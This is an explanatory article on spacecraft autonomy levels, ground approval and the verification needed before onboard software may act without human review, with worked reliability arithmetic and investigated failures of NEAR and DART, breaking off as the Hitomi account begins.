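# Verification and trust when spacecraft may act without ground approval

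## What do autonomy levels say about who may act?

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of an uncrewed spacecraft to run its own operations, in routine conditions or after a fault, for some period without intervention from Earth. Every spacecraft has a little autonomy, and engineers grade the amount with autonomy levels, numbered scales that run from a craft that people command in every detail to one that makes and carries out its own plans. These scales usually have a boundary between advisory autonomy, where the system diagnoses, forecasts or plans but a person must approve its proposals before they take effect, and acting autonomy, where the system carries out its own decisions. Moving from advisory to acting autonomy enlarges the system's authority, meaning the set of actions it may take without approval.

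### Operating a spacecraft from Earth

Operators rarely steer a spacecraft live. Planning teams write a timed list of commands, called a sequence, after negotiating its contents with the craft's engineers and the scientists who want observations. NASA's *Onboard Systems* explains that the central computer stores the sequence and that many commands begin when the onboard clock reaches a set count. The craft sends back telemetry, which consists of thousands of measurements, such as voltages, temperatures and switch positions, that people on the ground use to work out its state.

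Ground approval, in which operators review and release an action before the spacecraft executes it, is part of this routine. The team that runs the Perseverance rover on Mars reviews its commands at the end of every shift, together with a "radiation sheet" that gives the exact time to transmit each set. According to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, the team needs reserved time on the Deep Space Network, a group of very large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, and the reserved antenna has to point at Mars just as the rover wakes and turns its own antenna towards Earth.

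The commands then take between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. Telemetry takes as long to return, so a reply to a fault on Mars reaches the rover 6 to 44 minutes after the event, even if operators respond instantly. Gaps in contact can delay a response far longer than signal travel time does. Few missions have constant tracking, and radio links degrade or fail around solar conjunction, when the Sun lies almost between Earth and the spacecraft. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard that European space agencies and industry maintain together, requires a spacecraft to continue routine operations alone for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions, that period is typically ten days plus the length of the longest conjunction.

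*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) argues for future outer Solar System missions whose hardware can change its function through software. Such a spacecraft could have too many possible configurations for people on Earth to manage over a slow and intermittent link, so decisions about configuration, resources and science would have to be made on board. Every deep-space operator already faces these communication limits.

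### Fault management and safe mode

Because help from Earth is slow, spacecraft carry fault management, also called FDIR (failure detection, isolation and recovery). Detection usually means comparing a measurement with a limit. Isolation cuts off the failing unit to stop the damage spreading, and recovery restores the lost function, often by switching to a spare. ECSS arranges this work in a hierarchy in which the lowest level able to resolve a fault does so, and each level passes up what it cannot resolve. People on the ground are the top level.

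A command-loss timer is the simplest example of the principle. The timer counts down from a preset value, perhaps a week, and resets whenever the spacecraft receives a command. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a sign of a broken receiver and swaps to redundant hardware. The swap cannot wait for ground approval, because a spacecraft with a broken receiver could not receive that approval. People on the ground can also cause faults. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* lists the sequences and software updates they send among the ways human error reaches a spacecraft.

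When a fault threatens the whole spacecraft, fault management switches the spacecraft to safe mode, a minimal configuration that keeps it powered, warm and in contact until operators intervene. According to *Initialization*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, the spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode for as long as the planned contacts require, typically 14 days, and must still detect and respond to further faults during that time. The spacecraft enters safe mode automatically, but under the European standard it leaves only under ground control.

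A recent case shows how much can happen on a spacecraft before anyone on Earth knows. On 21 November 2026, the European-Japanese spacecraft BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury. When controllers regained its signal after a scheduled gap, they found that it had entered safe mode and the burn had been cut short. ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge* attributes this to a software glitch. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* that the burn was supposed to last 37 minutes, but achieved only about 77 percent of the planned change in velocity. The craft was nonetheless in a stable orbit.

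### Evidence and reliance

Several terms describe the grounds for letting software act in this way. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specified system does what the mission and its users need. Suppose a specification calls for the software to shed electrical load whenever the battery falls below 24 volts. A test in which it does so at 23.9 volts is verification. But if a healthy battery on that spacecraft often dips to 23.5 volts in shadow, the software will pass the test and still interrupt the mission every few hours. Only validation would catch this mistake. Assurance is all the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

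Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. But a team may rely on a poor planner that has so far been given only easy cases, or refuse to use a sound one.

### Six levels and two handovers

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) proposed a six-level scale for spacecraft, modelled on the levels that the car and aircraft industries use. Baker is an aerospace engineer in the defence industry, and Phillips is a technical adviser at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

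| Level | Name | What the onboard system does | What remains with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic spacecraft controllability | Enters safe mode when an anomaly occurs | All analysis and every other action |
| 1 | Ground systems assistance | Keeps the ground informed of its condition and surroundings | All commanding |
| 2 | Advanced assistance | Identifies faults, forecasts risks and devises plans to mitigate them | Evaluating, changing, approving and initiating those plans |
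| 3 | Partial automation | Carries out its own mitigation plans; proposes mission-level courses of action | Approving the mission-level proposals |
| 4 | Full automation | Develops and executes mission-level courses of action, then reports | Monitoring on a regular schedule; shared work on mission parameters |
| 5 | Autonomous | Sets mission parameters as well, and reports on request | Occasional oversight |

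The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most here. A Level 2 system can find a fault, forecast its consequences and work out a remedy, but the operator must initiate the remedy. At Level 3, the system acts on its mitigation plans without approval. Level 3 also adds some forecasting of mission needs, but the description of how the system reasons about faults hardly changes. In principle, the same diagnostic software could fly at both levels with one permission changed.

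Baker and Phillips are slightly inconsistent about Level 2. In their table, the system has no authority to act on its own, but in their text it has "little authority". The text is probably more accurate, because a Level 2 spacecraft presumably keeps the automatic safe mode it would have had at Level 0.

A Level 3 spacecraft may carry out a mitigation plan on its own, but not a mission-level course of action. A mitigation plan responds to something that has gone wrong or soon may, while a mission-level course of action determines what the spacecraft does to meet its objectives. The Level 3 system may draw up such a course of action but must present it to the ground. Only at Level 4 may the system go ahead and report afterwards. Calling a Level 3 spacecraft simply "autonomous" therefore hides the fact that its role in mission-level decisions is advisory.

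*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) extends the six levels to the software in control centres. As with spacecraft, this software needs a human to initiate its plans at Level 2 but not at Level 3. If a Level 2 spacecraft were paired with a Level 3 control centre, a plan could travel from the craft to Earth and return as a command without anyone having looked at it. The spacecraft would have waited for the ground, but it would not have had ground approval in the sense of a review by operators.

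### One battery fault at three levels

A hypothetical spacecraft illustrates the difference. It orbits Mars every two hours and passes through the planet's shadow on each orbit. In shadow, it runs on battery A and keeps battery B in reserve. One cell in battery A begins to fail, and the voltage drops slightly lower on each pass through shadow. The remedy is to move the load to battery B and switch off the radar, the instrument that uses the most power, whenever the spacecraft is in shadow.

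At Level 0 the onboard software detects only that the voltage has crossed a limit. To protect the spacecraft, it then carries out on its own a response fixed in advance, entering safe mode, shutting down the radar and turning the solar panels to the Sun. Nothing on board identifies the bad cell, so at the next contact operators read the telemetry, diagnose the fault, decide to change batteries and send the commands. Science stops until they have done so.

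The Level 2 system detects the trend before the voltage reaches the limit by comparing one shadow with the next. It attributes the sag to a cell in battery A and forecasts that the voltage will cross the limit in eleven orbits, a little under a day. It then plans a remedy and sends the plan to Earth. Operators can check the diagnosis against the raw voltages and may amend the plan, for example by turning off a heater instead of the radar, before deciding whether to send the command that starts it. If there is no contact within eleven orbits, even a correct plan goes unused, the voltage crosses the limit, and the craft drops into safe mode, as it would have at Level 0.

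With Level 3 authority, the same system detects the same trend, chooses the same plan and carries it out. It moves the load to battery B, turns the radar off in shadow, and then informs the operators in a report. A long gap in contact no longer delays the switch. But the sag might have come from a faulty voltage sensor rather than the battery. At Level 3, operators can only reverse the switch afterwards, whereas Level 2 gave them a chance to notice the fault first.

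The planner is invented, but simpler automatic power protection is ordinary engineering. *Fault Management In Small Satellites* (McDonald and Lightsey) makes recommendations for under-voltage lock-out, which disconnects equipment when the supply voltage falls too low. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) works through the example of a circuit breaker that opens when the current exceeds a threshold, and notes that most spacecraft already have one.

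The example also shows that the definitions are ambiguous. Level 3 permits fault mitigation but not mission planning. Switching off the radar mitigates a fault, but it also gives up observations, and choosing which ones to give up looks like mission planning. Baker and Phillips concede that their descriptions contain "undefined and flexibly interpreted terms". A project that adopted the scale would have to decide for itself where fault mitigation ends and mission planning begins.

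### The European levels grade something else

ECSS revised its standard in October 2025 and kept a four-level scale for executing mission operations. At E1, the ground controls routine operations in real time, and the spacecraft has a limited ability to keep itself safe. At E2, the spacecraft carries out operations the ground planned in advance, using a stored schedule of commands that run at a given time or position. At E3, events on board can also trigger operations, including stored control procedures. At E4, the spacecraft replans its own activities to reach goals. ADE's *Autonomy in Space Systems*, a page from a European robotics project, calls the upper three levels pre-planned, adaptive and goal-oriented.

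At higher levels on this scale, people still approve what the spacecraft does, but earlier and in more general terms. At E2, a spacecraft may work for days with nobody watching, but people have already approved every command and when it will run. At E3, they have approved each response, and events determine whether and when it runs. At E4, they approve a goal. ADE points out that nobody then knows precisely which low-level commands will follow from a high-level one, and that such systems need new approaches to verification and validation. Acting autonomy therefore depends on whether a person has decided on the particular action beforehand, and being out of contact is a poor sign of it.

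The E levels cover nominal operations only. ECSS grades data storage on a separate two-level scale, D1 and D2, and sets rules for fault management without grading it. An E level therefore cannot be converted into one of Baker and Phillips's levels. A spacecraft that follows a schedule written entirely on Earth is at E2, but it can still switch from a failed unit to a spare without ground approval.

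### Two things a single number hides

Safe mode fits poorly at the bottom of Baker and Phillips's scale because it has more authority than the far more sophisticated Level 2 planner, which is not allowed to switch off a heater. A Level 0 spacecraft has almost no ability to reason about its condition, yet it may halt the whole mission and shut down its instruments when one measurement is outside its limits. This authority can be given to very little software. On NASA's Magellan spacecraft, which mapped Venus, the minimal set of safing instructions took up one kilobyte of permanent memory.

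Authority and sophistication are separate, but scales that raise both together tend to hide the difference. Baker and Phillips define authority as the system's ability to control its own analysis, organising, deciding and acting, which combines capability and permission. Bajwa, in *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, separates them, noting that a system's autonomy is often distinct from its authority "to sense, decide, and act". Her eleven-level scale for space missions describes each level under four headings: observe, orient, decide and act. Her Level 0 allows no onboard decisions, and automatic safe mode first appears at Level 3, as a scripted response to failures. Because the same behaviour is Level 0 on one scale and Level 3 on hers, a level number means little unless the scale is named.

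The other difficulty is that one spacecraft can have different authority for different functions. JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) describes two ways of commanding a Mars rover. On tricky ground, the drivers send each move, such as five metres forward and then a right turn. Where the ground looks safe, they name a destination, and the rover uses its cameras to find its way there. The destination comes from Earth in both cases, but authority over the path changes with the terrain, perhaps from one day to the next, so no single level describes the rover.

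*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey, notes that designers can apply a different autonomy level to each task. It cites a NASA prototype called SMART, which broke a flight management system into functions so that each could have a suitable level. The survey also lists a six-level space scale on which two neighbouring levels both place the intelligent reasoning on the ground and differ only in whether a human or an autonomous system has control. ECSS likewise requires that operators be able to enable or disable each autonomous function separately.

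Baker and Phillips meant their scale for education and for communication with lawmakers, officials and the public, and they expect it to be useful in marketing. They write that it "provides little help to designers or builders of autonomy functionality for spacecraft". That seems right, because a designer needs to know, for each function, which actions the software may take, under what conditions, and how operators can withdraw the permission. A level also does not measure whether the technology is mature or deserves trust. Other researchers have proposed separate readiness levels for that.

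The later paper by Baker and colleagues instead assigns autonomy part by part, from a circuit breaker up to the whole power system. Higher elements can override lower ones. For example, solar panels that would otherwise lock in place might have to keep tracking the Sun because an instrument is in the middle of its main task. This is closer to what a designer could use, but it doesn't settle what evidence is needed to verify autonomy. Engineers normally verify a spacecraft by inspection, demonstration, analysis and test, and Baker and colleagues end by asking whether autonomy also needs other methods, perhaps independent simulations or a comparison with human performance.

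## Why would a system that may act need stronger verification than one that advises?

If a project raises a spacecraft from Level 2 to Level 3 without changing its diagnostic software, the software will make the same mistakes as before, and just as often. The case for verifying it more strongly therefore rests on what happens after a mistake. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Ground approval is a barrier between a wrong decision and its effect, because reviewers stop some of the wrong decisions that reach them.
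2. Acting autonomy removes that barrier.
3. The spacecraft should be at least as safe without the barrier as it was with it.
4. To achieve this, either the software must make fewer wrong decisions or another barrier must replace the reviewers, and the project has to show that this has happened.

An acting system therefore needs more verification, of the software or the new barrier. Lin and Logsdon take a similar view in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster from an internship at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They write that when AI systems move from advising people to acting for them, assurance has to combine evidence from several methods, system layers and stages of the system's life.

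However, reviewers can stop only what the software proposes. If the planner overlooks a failing battery cell, they have nothing to review, and the damage is the same whether the software advises or acts. The argument for stronger verification therefore applies to wrong actions but not to missed faults. It also assumes that reviewers catch errors in the actions proposed to them.

Letting a system act doesn't always remove human review, since people can approve its responses in advance, as at the European level E3. A circuit breaker acts without approval, but engineers can test every state it has. They can't test a system this way when it has too many possible decisions to list. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can list the decisions and fix the correct answers beforehand unless the environment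 is especially simple. Engineers then have to verify how the system decides.

Requiring equal safety is a choice. A project might accept more risk on a cheap spacecraft, or on one that has already finished its main mission. It can also reduce the risk by limiting the system's authority, an option missing from premise 4. According to Freed's *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, NASA originally intended the Remote Agent control software to run the Deep Space One probe for its entire mission, but the software ultimately had only partial control for two weeks, during a non-critical period. This limited the damage its errors could do without improving the software itself.

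### What approval is worth

Suppose a system makes *n* decisions, a fraction *p* of them are hazardous, and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the hazardous ones. The expected number of harmful acts is *np* without approval and *np*(1 − *c*) with it. An illustrative case, not taken from any mission, has 1,000 decisions, of which one in 1,000 is hazardous, and reviewers who catch 95 percent of the hazardous ones.

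| | With ground approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful acts | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harmful act | about 5% | about 63% |

The second row uses a formula from Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study of how far testing can show that software is reliable. If each of *n* inputs has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This row matters more than the average when a single harmful act could end the mission.

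To match the advisory system, the acting system needs a hazard rate of *p*(1 − *c*), which is 0.00005, or one decision in 20,000. The software must therefore improve by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), here 20. This factor depends only on the share of hazardous decisions the reviewers catch, and would be 2 if they caught half and 100 if they caught 99 percent.

### Showing the lower rate

A project also has to show that the software has reached the lower failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the relevant bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm being studied. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *n* gives the number of trials that must all succeed to show with 95 percent confidence that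 the rate is no higher than *p*. For small *p*, this number is very close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For the advisory system, with its limit of one in 1,000, that means about 3,000 failure-free trials. The acting system needs about 60,000.

The advisory case also requires evidence that reviewers catch 95 percent of errors, as assumed, but this takes much less work. By the same rule, if reviewers catch all 59 of 59 planted errors, we can be 95 percent confident that they miss no more than one in twenty. If the software and reviewers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so 3,000 trials of the software and 59 of the reviewers support roughly the same claim as the 60,000 trials that software acting without review would need. However, the confidence that both limits hold together could be as low as 90 percent.

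The figure of 60,000 trials understates the difficulty, because software with a true failure rate of exactly one in 20,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of completing them without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 570,000. A failure late in the test is also a setback. Littlewood and Wright, of City University's Centre for Software Reliability in London, note that developers of safety-critical software must usually find and remove the fault behind any failure, then decide how long the next failure-free run should be.

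A project could instead tolerate a few failures and estimate the failure rate directly, but that takes longer. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives a formula for the width of the confidence interval. If the limit is one failure in 20,000 trials and the true rate is half that, the formula implies that the project would need about 154,000 trials to keep the interval under the limit.

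Whether such numbers are practical depends on how often the system decides and how fast a computer can replay its decisions. Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. They calculated an expected test time of more than a million years for a controller that handles ten inputs a second, as in an aircraft, but only 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A spacecraft planner is closer to the slow system, and its target here is far less strict. At ten minutes per simulated decision, 60,000 trials would take one computer about 14 months and a hundred computers about four days.

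Butler and Finelli warn against relying on this advantage. Slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and a person or program must also check whether each answer was right. For a planner with many acceptable plans, checking could be the larger burden. If an engineer needed 15 minutes to judge each plan, 60,000 plans would take about eight years of full-time work, while 3,000 would take about five months.

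Flight experience can't supply the trials, because a spacecraft making one decision a day would need 164 years to make 60,000. Freed points out that new automation on commercial aircraft goes through extensive flight tests, and that when faults emerge later, pilots can take over at once or abandon the flight cheaply. Space missions are too infrequent and unforgiving for this, so most of the trials have to come from simulation. The mix of simulated cases then has to resemble the mission. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects an unrepresentative mix by re-weighting the results for each class of situation. If passes through shadow made up 5 percent of the test cases but 40 percent of the mission, each failure in shadow would count eight times as much.

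### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of the software's. But reviewers often work from the same telemetry as the software and may rely on the same engineering model of the spacecraft. If a miscalibrated sensor causes the planner to err, it may mislead the reviewers as well. Suppose that a fifth of the hazardous decisions have such shared causes and reviewers catch none of these. Approval then lets through 0.24 harmful acts instead of 0.05, and the acting system has to be only about four times as good, not 20. Shared errors therefore weaken the argument for stronger verification, because less protection is lost when ground approval is removed. The same problem arises with redundant software, where Butler and Finelli found no adequate justification for assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

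Counting harmful acts also ignores differences in how bad they are. Operators can reverse an unnecessary switch to battery B at the next contact, so the human barrier still gives some protection, though later. They can't replace fuel that the thrusters have burned. Only review beforehand can prevent the loss from an irreversible action, so a project would sensibly set *p* much lower for these actions than for the rest.

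Decisions also affect each other. Once the planner has moved the load to battery B, it must make its next decision with no spare battery, and an early mistake can lead to several more. Ground approval interrupts this chain because people check the spacecraft's state before each step. Without approval, the chain can continue until the next contact. Lin and Logsdon cite these closed-loop interactions as one reason exhaustive testing is impractical.

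The interactions also make the count of trials unreliable. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, observe that successive decisions by a car's safety monitor may be linked in time or by logic, so independence is "only approximate, at best". Six hundred simulated missions of 100 decisions each contain 60,000 decisions, but they may amount to only 600 independent trials if one early mistake can spoil a whole mission. A clean result would then show that no more than one mission in 200 fails, a much weaker claim than 60,000 independent trials would support.

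False alarms may be the most important omission. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a car that warns its driver to brake with one that brakes by itself. In the paper's model, both cars have the same chance of a false alarm because they use the same sensors and logic. But a mistaken warning annoys the driver and erodes their confidence, while mistaken emergency braking can lead to a rear-end collision. Similarly, a false alarm from a Level 2 planner takes up some of the operators' time, while one from a Level 3 planner can switch off a healthy unit.

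Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed detections. That preference is sensible when the software only advises and a reviewer checks its advice. If the project then gives the software authority to act without changing the alarm threshold, the software will still meet its specification, but the specification will be wrong for its new use. Changing the permission therefore calls for new validation as well as more verification.

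A single *p* would hide the problem because it combines false alarms with missed faults. Salako and Muhammad showed that when records do not specify which kind of failure occurred, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. They also describe how an intervention destroys the evidence of whether it was needed. If a car brakes and nothing happens, that does not prove it needed to brake. Likewise, after a Level 3 spacecraft switches batteries, nobody can observe whether battery A would have failed. When operators reject a Level 2 system's proposal, they can check its forecast against later telemetry, so the advisory system produces better evidence about its own false alarms.

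### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection to this argument is that waiting for approval often has drawbacks on a spacecraft. Freed explains why mission managers distrust intelligent control software, but also argues that removing communication delays lets a spacecraft respond faster to threats and keep operating when it loses contact, which improves safety during faults.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, a warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger and the driver then responds in time, while automatic braking needs only the recognition. If a spacecraft recognised 99 percent of emergencies and approval came in time for 70 percent of those, a system that only advised would prevent about 69 percent of the losses and one that could act would prevent 99 percent, assuming the remedy worked.

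An acting system may also make better decisions because it can collect information for longer. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that a computer can reduce false alarms by collecting information until the last possible moment, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Similarly, the battery planner at Level 2 has to send its proposal early enough for a contact with Earth, perhaps after only two or three voltage sags. At Level 3 it could observe ten of the eleven orbits before switching, and would be less likely to mistake a passing disturbance for a failing cell. The hazard rate *p* might therefore fall just because the system no longer has to wait for people.

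The opinion piece *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, in The Space Review, describes an extreme case in which an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit has seconds to evade an approaching spacecraft. The article attributes the delay in getting ground approval partly to distance, but a signal takes only about an eighth of a second to reach that orbit. Nearly all of the delay would come from people noticing the threat, analysing it and obtaining permission. Up to a point, faster review would therefore help such a satellite as much as autonomy would, which is not true at Mars.

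Let *q* be the fraction of decisions in which waiting for approval causes a loss as bad as one harmful act. The expected loss over *n* decisions is *np*(1 − *c*) + *nq* with approval and *np* without it. For the same software, the two are equal when *q* = *pc*, meaning that waiting causes as many losses as the reviewers prevent. With the earlier numbers, the break-even point is 0.00095, so the acting system is safer overall if waiting causes a loss more often than about once in 1,050 decisions.

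Losses from waiting are often smaller than the loss of a spacecraft, because safe mode limits them, but even small losses can outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose one proposal in five misses its contact, and each time the craft enters safe mode and loses five days of science. Waiting then loses an average of one day per decision. If a hazardous act would lose 1,000 days, the reviewers save 0.95 days per decision. Acting without review therefore loses slightly less time on average, though a project might reasonably prefer the certain loss of a few days to a small chance of losing the spacecraft.

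Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar expected-value comparison for choosing between a person and a machine, based on the probabilities of misses and false alarms, how serious each would be, and how often failures occur. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002), in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation*, pointed out that this considered only the accuracy of a response, not its speed. They cited a related 1999 analysis by Inagaki that compared human and automatic control when time is short, such as when an engine fails just before an aircraft is committed to take-off.

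Averages can mislead here, because the cost of delay is usually concentrated in a few decisions. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 decisions are urgent and that waiting has a one in ten chance of causing a loss in each, while the other 980 can wait safely. The project then has three options:

| Who decides | Expected harmful acts | Expected losses from waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground approves all 1,000 decisions | 0.05 | 2 | 2.05 |
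| Spacecraft acts alone on all 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spacecraft acts alone on the 20 urgent ones | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

Letting the system act on every decision halves the expected losses, but letting it act only on urgent ones cuts them by a factor of about 30. The harm from delay is therefore a strong argument for giving the system authority over particular decisions, but a poor one for giving it general authority. Limiting authority this way assumes that the system can tell which decisions are urgent, and someone would have to verify that too.

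### Safer, and still in need of more verification

An acting system can need more verification than an advisory one even when it is less dangerous. In the table, the spacecraft that acts alone on everything has half the expected losses of the advisory arrangement. But halving the hazard rate would save 0.5 expected losses in the acting system and only 0.025 in the advisory one, because reviewers would have caught most of those errors anyway. The acting system's saving is 20 times as large, the same factor of 1/(1 − *c*) as before, and losses from delay don't affect this ratio.

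The reply refutes one version of the argument. In this example, the acting system could have a hazard rate of 0.00205, more than twice that of the advisory system, and still match it overall. About 1,500 trials without a failure would be enough to show that, half as many as the advisory system needs. A project that wanted only to be no worse off than before would have no reason to demand 60,000 trials. For urgent decisions alone, the software could be wrong about one time in ten and still do as well as waiting.

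*Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, a paper by Jones, Stafford and colleagues from several US space agencies, defines a trusted system as one that has met the confidence threshold of whoever assesses it. At a minimum, the assessor should be confident that letting the system act is better than waiting for the ground. For an emergency response, that minimum can be low, but it can still be worth testing well beyond it, because no reviewer would have had the chance to stop the errors that testers find. For example, a spacecraft with a dead receiver is probably lost if nothing swaps the hardware, so even a mediocre command-loss timer is better than none. But a faulty timer may swap away from a healthy receiver while the operators are out of contact and unable to prevent it.

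## What has gone wrong when spacecraft acted on their own?

Automatic responses have crippled or destroyed several spacecraft whose hardware was working when the trouble began. Official investigations describe four cases in detail: NEAR in 1998, DART in 2005, and Hitomi and Schiaparelli in 2016. In each case, the onboard software took an action it was authorized to take, but on a false premise.

A command-loss timer can fail because of wrong data, a wrong parameter or wrong logic. The data is wrong if the onboard clock runs fast. The parameter is wrong if someone entered one day instead of seven as the preset value. The logic is wrong if the timer fails to reset when a command arrives during some other operation. Engineers need different tests for each fault, because a simulation with perfect sensors can't show how the software responds to wrong data, and inspecting the code may not reveal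 a wrong number in a separate table.

### NEAR's aborted burn

The NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) spacecraft was on its way to orbit the asteroid Eros when it began a main engine burn on 20 December 1998. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes, but the software shut the engine down within a fraction of a second. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 1999), the review board's report, reconstructs what followed.

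The software had authority to abort the burn if the accelerometers detected an uncontrolled sideways push, and engineers had set the limit at 0.10 metres per second squared. Ignition normally jolted the spacecraft, and this time the jolt probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. The accelerometers measured it correctly, but the limit was too low, so the software classified a normal ignition as dangerous.

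The abort triggered a stored script that was supposed to leave NEAR safely facing the Sun. The script lacked a command to hand attitude control back from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel. So the thrusters began the turn, and the script cut their power 24 seconds after the abort. The wheels took over but couldn't stop the turn in time, and NEAR swung past the Sun. Controllers lost its signal 37 seconds after the abort and heard nothing for 27 hours.

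NEAR's software also had authority to fire the thrusters to remove excess rotation, which is called a momentum dump. The first dump began almost 38 minutes after the abort, when the spacecraft had probably settled by itself. As the dump ended, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds. Because of the missing command, the software used them to turn the spacecraft back towards the Sun, which restored much of the rotation the dump had just removed. A second dump began five minutes after the first. A protection rule then started a backup computer, whose default settings switched control back to the wheels.

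That should have ended the trouble, as it did in simulation, but in flight NEAR made 15 dumps over about eight and a half hours and lost 29 kilograms of fuel. The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 errors in the software and its data tables, but it never fully explained the later dumps. A low-voltage shutdown had erased the detailed records.

Simulating an aborted burn would have exposed the faulty script. The team had tested the burn commands on a simulator with replicas of the flight processors, but only for a burn that went to plan. When investigators later simulated an abort, the script caused trouble every time. A version from NEAR's only previous main engine burn, in July 1997, had contained the missing command, and nobody could establish when or why it disappeared. Data from that burn also showed the ignition jolt. The spacecraft's system engineer did not take part in the final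 command review, which missed the error.

The ground could not have approved the abort in time. A signal took 20 minutes and 42 seconds each way, so permission to stop the engine would have arrived 26 minutes after the burn was due to end. It is less clear whether the ground could have approved the dumps. A reply to the abort could have reached NEAR after 41 minutes, before it had wasted most of the fuel, but operators had only 37 seconds of signal to go on and the spacecraft was soon tumbling. Banning unapproved recovery actions would not have been safe either. The board concluded that fault protection may have prolonged the episode, but that it also kept the battery from running completely flat.

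The team made a successful replacement burn on 3 January 1999, and NEAR reached Eros 13 months late with no fuel margin. It then orbited Eros for a year (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*). The board judged that the autonomy system "performed every action it was designed to perform". By that account, the main failure was in validation, because the design could not protect the fuel in the situation that arose.

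### DART's collision

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) had the broadest authority of the four. NASA launched it on 15 April 2005 to approach a communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it during a 24-hour mission. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, DART could not receive commands from the ground, which the project considered consistent with a demonstration of autonomy.

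DART's navigation software compared its running estimate of position and velocity with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the main GPS receiver's data. But the receiver's velocity measurement was off by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart reintroduced an error. The estimate then drifted until the next restart, about three minutes later, and this cycle continued throughout the mission. The thrusters used far too much fuel because they kept correcting for errors that were partly imaginary.

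A wrong parameter kept the cycle of restarts going. A number called the gain set how heavily the software weighted new measurements against its existing estimate. Late in development, engineers lowered the gain, which gave the estimate too much weight. When investigators analysed pre-flight test data with the original gain, the repeated restarts stopped.

The approach logic made matters worse. DART had to fly through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM, before its optical sensor would start measuring the distance to the satellite. It missed by less than two metres, so the sensor kept supplying accurate directions but no distances, and DART steered straight at the satellite. Collision avoidance started 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that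 it was 130 metres away and retreating.

Both spacecraft survived, but DART met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations. The board's chairman, Scott Croomes, told reporters there was "not one single cause", according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* (2006). Removing any one of several errors would have prevented the failure.

Unlike NEAR's autonomy system, DART's navigation software didn't meet its own specification. It was required to tolerate a velocity error of two metres per second, but it failed with an error of less than one. Tests didn't reveal this because the simulated GPS receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team thought the software didn't use that measurement, so nobody saw a need to correct the real receiver or make the simulated one realistic. Because of schedule pressure, the project then skipped testing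 the new gain with the flight hardware and software.

Ground approval would probably have helped DART. The spacecraft flew as planned for about eight hours and hit MUBLCOM less than 11 hours into the mission. Operators noticed irregular navigation before the close approach and excessive fuel use as it got under way, but they could only watch. Signal delay was negligible in low Earth orbit. The plan took DART to positions about three kilometres and then one kilometre behind its target, and it could sensibly have been required to wait for permission at either one. Operators would have had good reason to refuse, though they might still have let it continue because they had seen the symptoms but not the cause.

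### Hitomi's break-up

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite that orbited Earth every 96 minutes. It broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, traces the loss to a false estimate of the satellite's rotation, followed by a safe mode that fired the thrusters the wrong way. All times here are in Japan Standard Time.

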